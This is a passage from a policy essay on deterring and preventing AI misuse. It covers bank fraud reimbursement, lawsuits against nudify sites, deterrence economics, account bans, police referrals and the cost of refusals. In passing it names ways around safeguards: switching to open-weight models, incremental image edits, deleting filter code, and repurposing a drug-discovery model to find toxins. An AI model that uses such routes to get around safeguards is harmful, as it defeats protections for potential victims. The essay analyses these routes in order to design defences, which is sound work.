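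The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. Its best evidence is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut their rates by 52 to 94 per cent, while none of the five that had received the least cut theirs by more than 23 per cent. Some of that gap may be chance, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway. But payment firms told Frontier that the rule led them to add or speed up controls, such as holding suspicious payments and monitoring incoming ones.

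The firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so Frontier puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million. But some fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rule doesn't cover and where losses rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, the true saving would be £34 million, less than the firms spent. Fraud might also have kept growing without the rule, in which case the rule saved more than Frontier estimated.

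Frontier found no evidence that customers became careless once the bank covered their losses, perhaps because only 24 per cent of consumers knew the rule existed.

The rule should also work when the fraudster runs an open-weight model at home, because the bank only has to notice that a pensioner is sending her savings to an account opened last week.

### A company that sued the misusers

In December 2024 Microsoft itself sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139, which had used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI service and resold the access. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on. Two months later the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to the police in several countries.

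The members' reaction suggests some were frightened. After the seizure, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft had the account records and the money to trace the network, and it could begin without a prosecutor's permission. It also had a strong motive, because the thieves were using its customers' accounts. A company has much less reason to sue over a stranger harmed by its product, so private lawsuits can't replace a duty to protect victims.

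### Lawful speech, small firms and foresight

The most serious drawback of penalising platforms is that they may remove lawful material. Suppose a platform thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a removal request is valid. Leaving the picture up risks a $53,088 penalty, while deleting it costs almost nothing, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act protects platforms that delete lawful images in good faith. A politician could exploit this to get an embarrassing but genuine photograph removed. A right to contest removals, which American copyright law provides, would reduce the problem, as would a penalty for knowingly false requests.

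The NO FAKES bill would give everyone a federal right over realistic AI replicas of their voice and likeness, sexual or not. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor what users upload. A platform facing that sum would probably delete many parodies that a court would allow. Strict duties are much easier to justify for sexual images, which rarely have any value as political speech.

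Image generators present the same choice on a larger scale. Fontana and colleagues' sample had about 32 other image conversations for each abusive one, so switching the feature off would have affected many people besides the abusers. Filtering requests is better, but it is hard because users often sexualise a picture through a series of small edits.

Small firms have a fair complaint too, because a compliance team takes a far larger share of a five-person company's income than of X's. Legislators can exempt small services from paperwork such as annual risk reports while still requiring them to remove an image when a victim asks. Asking more of large firms has precedent. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) shows that American law already makes large companies police third parties in areas such as environmental and consumer protection.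 But a removal duty would be pointless for developers that publish a model's weights, because they can't remove anything from a user's computer.

Companies also argue that they can't foresee what users will do, which is a reasonable defence for some AI systems. Krook describes a "responsibility gap" in which an AI agent commits a crime that neither its user nor its developer predicted, though he would still hold developers strictly liable for some serious harms. It is a poor defence for Grok because, as AI Forensics points out, simple requests worked and users didn't have to get around any safeguard. The Centre for Information Resilience notes that there was far less visible abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards. A sensible rule would penalise a company for leaving out precautions that its competitors already take, not for every harmful picture.

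A more general worry is that companies acting as enforcers can gain power without being accountable to anyone, as Van Loo warns in *The New Gatekeepers*. A bank, for example, can close a customer's account on suspicion, without a trial.

### Services with nothing to seize

The threat of penalties works badly on companies that are anonymous, foreign or poor. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one American company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000. That is a respectable result for a city government, but people elsewhere can still use a site that blocks Californians to make fake nude images of them.

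On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still available in the EU. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but an anonymous operator with no European assets has little reason to comply with it.

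Governments can also meet resistance from the company's own country. The United States is joining the legal challenge to X's €120 million fine, Law360 reports. Ofcom fined the American forum 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and 4chan's lawyer said the forum wouldn't pay.

When a service won't obey, a government can turn to the companies the service relies on. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. Losing one supplier was enough to close MrDeepfakes, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe earlier research in which sites that lost their payment processors switched to cryptocurrency or less scrupulous advertisers.

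Blocking a site probably discourages casual users most. Anyone with a VPN can get around it, but few visitors to the seized booter sites had hidden their IP addresses. A fifteen-year-old who finds the app won't load may well give up, while the regulars on a deepfake forum would tell each other where to find the next one.

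## Where must prevention replace punishment?

A blocked website can stop a casual visitor who has no fear of the police. So can a chatbot that refuses a request or a bank that holds a payment for a day. These measures also inconvenience honest people, so where the threat of punishment works, it is usually the better choice. Prevention has to carry the load in three situations:

- Nobody can identify the offender, or no court can reach him.
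- He has nothing to lose that outweighs his aim.
- The harm would be so great that even one success is too many.

Becker's rule explains the first two situations. The expected penalty is p × F, where p is the chance of punishment and F is its cost to the offender, so it falls to almost nothing if either is close to zero. In the third situation, the threat of punishment may deter almost everyone, but the few who remain may still do too much harm.

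### Offenders who can't pay

Lawyers faced a version of this problem long before AI. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes the "disappearing defendant", who never comes to court, from the "judgment-proof" defendant, who can't pay what they owe.

Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because a court can't take more than he has (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). The higher fines in the AI Fraud Deterrence Act would therefore add nothing to the threat he faces.

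Shavell's model of accidents also fits a small company that is careless about misuse. Suppose a start-up with $30,000 runs an image generator, and a $500 filter would cut the chance of a $100,000 harm from 2 to 1 per cent. The company ought to buy the filter, because it would prevent $1,000 of expected harm. But the company can lose at most $30,000, so the filter would save it only 1 per cent of that, or $300. The company therefore doesn't buy it.

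The outcome changes under a negligence rule, where a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. The filter then removes the start-up's whole expected liability of $600, so it is worth buying. This supports laws that specify precautions, at least for firms too small to pay for the damage they could cause.

Shavell considers several other remedies. Courts can hold a richer party liable if it controls the offender, which is one reason to put duties on platforms and banks. Legislators can require insurance, though that doesn't help against someone who intends the harm. Regulators can demand precautions in advance. Prison can deter people without savings, because they can still lose their liberty. But prison, like any other court penalty, means little to an attacker who expects to die or an intelligence officer whose government won't extradite her.

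### When one failure is too many

Suppose a penalty deters nine in ten of the people who would otherwise commit a crime, and the other one succeeds. The table applies this to two crimes, using invented numbers.

| | AI-assisted fraud | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts if nothing deterred anyone | 1,000 | 20 |
| Harm from each success | $10,000 | 10,000 deaths |
| Attempts that remain | 100 | 2 |
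| Harm that remains | $1 million | 20,000 deaths |

A success rate that leaves a hundred frauds is excellent, because banks could reimburse the victims and stopping those last frauds might cost more than $1 million. The same rate would be a catastrophe for a deadly attack, because nobody can compensate the dead.

If a penalty has a 90 per cent chance of deterring each of the 20 attackers, and they decide independently, the chance that it deters all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of no attack, the penalty would need a 99.7 per cent chance of deterring each attacker. No penalty or warning that researchers have measured comes close to that. Even 90 per cent is a generous assumption, since people willing to kill thousands are probably among the least worried about prison.

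Extra barriers help because their effects can multiply. If two preventive measures each stop nine in ten attackers and fail independently, the expected number of attacks falls from 2 to 0.02. But an attacker with the skill to get past one may well get past the other.

### Changing the situation

Situational crime prevention focuses on the setting of a crime instead of the character of the criminal. The criminologist Ronald Clarke did much to found the field, and he and Derek Cornish sorted its methods into five groups. A steering lock increases the effort of stealing a car. A camera raises the risk of getting caught, and a dye tag that ruins a stolen coat reduces the reward. Keeping rival football fans apart removes a provocation, and a clear sign removes the excuse of not knowing the rule.

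AI misuse has counterparts to most of these. The table's last two columns are judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | What it changes | Whom it mostly stops | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by a hosted model | Effort | Schoolboys and other beginners | Anyone who runs an open-weight model or hides the purpose |
| Identity checks | Risk | Fraudsters and abusers who would have used their own names | States, and gangs with stolen identities |
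| Account bans | Effort | Casual users | Scam centres and propaganda contractors |
| Staged release | Effort | Hackers who need the newest abilities | Anyone who can wait for an open-weight equivalent |
| Screening of DNA orders | Effort and risk | Attackers without a specialist laboratory | A state with its own programme |
| Payment delays | Reward | Fraudsters, wherever they live | Those who can get the victim to pay in cryptocurrency |

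Refusals work best when the request reveals its purpose, as when someone asks an app to undress a classmate. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that a fraudulent email can look just like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write fraudulent emails would also refuse many honest customers.

Providers can also set stricter limits for some users than for others. OpenAI announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give users it believes are under 18 less practical information about weapons (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat with someone who keeps returning to the idea of hurting another person. Such limits suit the youngest plotters, who may have no other source of expert help and may not yet be committed to an attack.

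Identity checks can keep misusers out and also help deter them. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that AI developers could screen their users against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, as banks do, and that companies renting out computing power could extend the checks they already make. A user who has shown his passport has good reason to think the police could find him, so the check strengthens the threat of punishment for people a court can reach.

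In a staged release, a company first gives a few trusted users access to a model with a dangerous ability. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skill, only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The best open-weight models trail hosted ones in hacking by six or seven months, so such a restriction gives defenders roughly that much time.

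Prevention can also target the stage at which an attacker has to physically make a biological or chemical weapon. In 2021 two researchers changed a drug-discovery program so that it favoured toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. On a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins within hours and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The program relied on public data and software, so no provider could have refused the request. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think controls outside AI probably matter more here, such as requiring companies that make chemicals to order to screen what customers ask for. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of dangerous microbes and check who the customer is. One company that skips these checks could undo much of their benefit, which is an argument for making them compulsory.

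Payment delays make fraud less profitable. A fraudster who expects $10,000 from his calls, and would pay $200,000 to avoid the sentence, stops only if he thinks the chance of conviction is above 1 in 20. If a one-day hold lets half his victims realise what is happening and cancel, he expects $5,000 and stops if he thinks the chance is above 1 in 40. Prevention and punishment can therefore reinforce each other, even when prevention only partly succeeds.

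### When PayPal cut off the booters

The booter market provides some of the best evidence that denial can work without an arrest. In 2015 researchers posed as customers of nearly two dozen booters to find out which PayPal accounts received the payments. PayPal then closed the accounts and seized the balances. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, reported that a booter's PayPal account lasted about three and a half days on average after that. More than half a dozen booters switched to Bitcoin, which sharply reduced their active customers.

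*Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy) used records that hackers later leaked from vDOS, one of the largest booter services, to compare its business before and after PayPal acted. According to figures in KrebsOnSecurity (2017), vDOS had taken an average of $28,523 a month through PayPal over the previous five months, and by August 2015 that had fallen by 44 per cent. Bitcoin payments rose by 71 per cent, which replaced about half of the loss, so the site's combined income from PayPal and Bitcoin fell by only about a sixth at first.

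The damage to vDOS grew over the following year. It tried other card processors, which brought in $18,167 in September 2015. But these companies seem to have closed its accounts once they realised what it sold, and by June 2016 this income had fallen to $1,700. In its last full month the site earned just over $20,000, about half its peak. Attacks fell from nearly 100,000 a month to under 60,000.

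Most customers who had relied on PayPal left and never came back. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) likewise found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that people who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. These customers probably included many of the casual users who later visited the seized booters without hiding their addresses. The fall at vDOS lasted much longer than the roughly six-week fall after the largest police takedown.

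But these records come from one site, so they can't show how many customers gave up and how many went to a booter that still took cards. The attack records are also incomplete. By the end, vDOS was earning about twice as much in Bitcoin as before PayPal acted, so it had kept or found customers willing to go to more trouble to pay. Paying in cryptocurrency is also easier now than in 2015, so fewer people might give up today.

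A nudify app probably has much the same kind of customers as a booter, young and curious people who pay by card. Cutting off its payments should stop many of them, including those in places where prosecutors aren't interested. It would not stop people who already have a free image generator on their own computers.

### Banned users who come back

Closing an account is the quickest thing a provider can do, but it only works if the person can't easily open another. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her first. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, explained that the company has a system for recognising banned users who return. The system missed the attacker's second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had published her name.

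Scam centres and propaganda contractors treat bans as routine, and some groups use several companies' models. OpenAI noted in its February 2026 report that misusers may use different models at different stages of an operation, so a ban by one company may interrupt only one stage. Reports like this describe individual cases and don't show what share of banned users come back or move to another provider.

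Bans can still expose an operation. In August 2026 OpenAI closed a group of Russian accounts promoting a supposed research institute based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a website full of copied academic work and an index of "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people. Publishing the details lets other platforms look for the same network, which a ban alone would not.

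### Telling the police

Banning a user without reporting him to the police can be the worst response. The ban warns him that he has been noticed, and he can switch to another provider or run a model on his own computer, while nobody who could intervene in person knows about him.

O'Leary writes that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account and passed it to human reviewers. They closed the account but didn't report it, because they saw no sign of "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for reporting. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will act. It says it would report the same account today.

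We can't know whether a police visit would have prevented the attack. But it would have given officers a chance to ask about guns in the house, talk to her family and act on what they learned. A referral can therefore lead to prevention as well as punishment. British police have tried something similar with booter customers. Collier and colleagues report that after one site's customer list leaked in 2015, officers visited about 50 people who had registered, which isn't a crime, and told them that booter attacks were illegal. The Cambridge team's model starts in 2016, so it can't show whether those visits worked.

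OpenAI made more than 200 referrals over possible violence between July and September 2026. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo points out that it hasn't said how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the figure compares with earlier months. One of the two cases OpenAI cites involves a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about plans for killing his son, aged eight, and for attacks on the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody, then went home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer complains that investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

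OpenAI reports child abuse material far more often than violent conversations. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse cases in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. An abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent conversation may be fiction, research or despair. Governments asked for the content of users' conversations only 146 times in the same six months, so OpenAI passes on far more on its own initiative than investigators request.

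Scanning everyone's conversations for violent plans can flag far more innocent people than plotters, because plotters are so rare. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A system that catches 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users will flag 900 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. Even if human reviewers then recognise every plotter and clear 99 per cent of the rest, the company will report about 5,000 innocent people to the police, more than five for each plotter.

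Legal pressure could lead companies to report too many users. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. A company that fears such lawsuits, and faces no penalty for a mistaken report, has an incentive to report anyone who seems suspicious. It may also resist outside checks on its decisions. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case.

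### What prevention costs

Almost any barrier to misuse also blocks some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They suggest judging a measure by two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from ordinary use. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuse the measure prevents divided by the share of ordinary use it blocks. If the product of the two is above 1, the harm prevented is greater than the benefit lost.

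Suppose one request in 1,000 to a chatbot is a misuse, and each misuse does 200 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The total harm from misuse is then about 0.2 times the total good from ordinary use (the value ratio). A crude filter might catch 26 per cent of misuses and wrongly block 9 per cent of ordinary requests, the rates Anderljung and Hazell give for an early OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text. Its targetedness ratio is 26 ÷ 9, or 2.9. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.58, which is below 1, so the filter does more harm than good. A filter that caught 90 per cent of misuses and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of ordinary requests would raise the product to 18.

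For extreme harms, even the crude filter is worth having. If only one request in a million came from someone designing a pathogen, but each did a billion times as much harm as an ordinary request does good, the value ratio would be 1,000 and the product about 2,900. A complete ban on an app that only undresses people in images would block almost no legitimate use.

Some harms of prevention are hard to fit into these ratios. A provider that reads conversations to report plotters also reads those of people who are ill, frightened or in trouble with their own government, and some of them will stop asking for help. Identity checks shut out people without documents, and dissidents who have good reason to use false names.

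Restricting access to models also concentrates power. When a company releases a model only to selected organisations, it decides whose software gets repaired first. A small hospital that isn't on the list will still be exposed when attackers get an equivalent model. Anderljung and Hazell warn that keeping academics away from the most advanced models would make it harder for society to examine them. Published figures would let outsiders judge how providers use this power. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to including the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

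The last is displacement to open-weight models. If honest users and misusers left a restricted model at the same rate, the harm prevented and the benefit lost would shrink in equal proportion. But a determined blackmailer will probably go to more trouble to switch than a nurse with a question about overdoses. The provider also can't log what users do after they leave. For some offenders within reach of the police, a provider may therefore do better to keep monitoring and report them than to refuse every suspicious request.

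### What has changed since 2023

Anderljung and Hazell argued that limits on what AI can do, or on who can use it, are justified when other measures aren't enough, the harm is large and the limits can be precise. They preferred to deal with misuse later, by stopping its spread or punishing it, because by then there is more evidence of what the person intended, and that reasoning has held up well.

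Several of Anderljung and Hazell's proposals are now normal practice. Providers ban accounts, report some users to the police and hold back their most dangerous models. The European Union has made it compulsory to mark AI-generated content and has banned systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. They had cited one such app, DeepNude, as an example of a capability that ought not to exist. Detectors of AI-written text have also improved. OpenAI's early tool caught 26 per cent of such texts, and today's best catch 97 per cent, as long as nobody has tried to disguise them.

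But many of their measures assume people use a model through its developer's service. They recognised that users with full access to a model could switch off its safeguards, and gave the example of an early image generator whose filter users could remove by deleting a few lines of code. In 2023 the models open to such tampering were much weaker than today's. Refusals, bans and identity checks now mostly restrain people who don't know how to run an open-weight model, don't want to make the effort, or need an ability no open-weight model yet has. Barriers outside the model, such as payment delays and the screening of orders for DNA and chemicals, therefore matter more.
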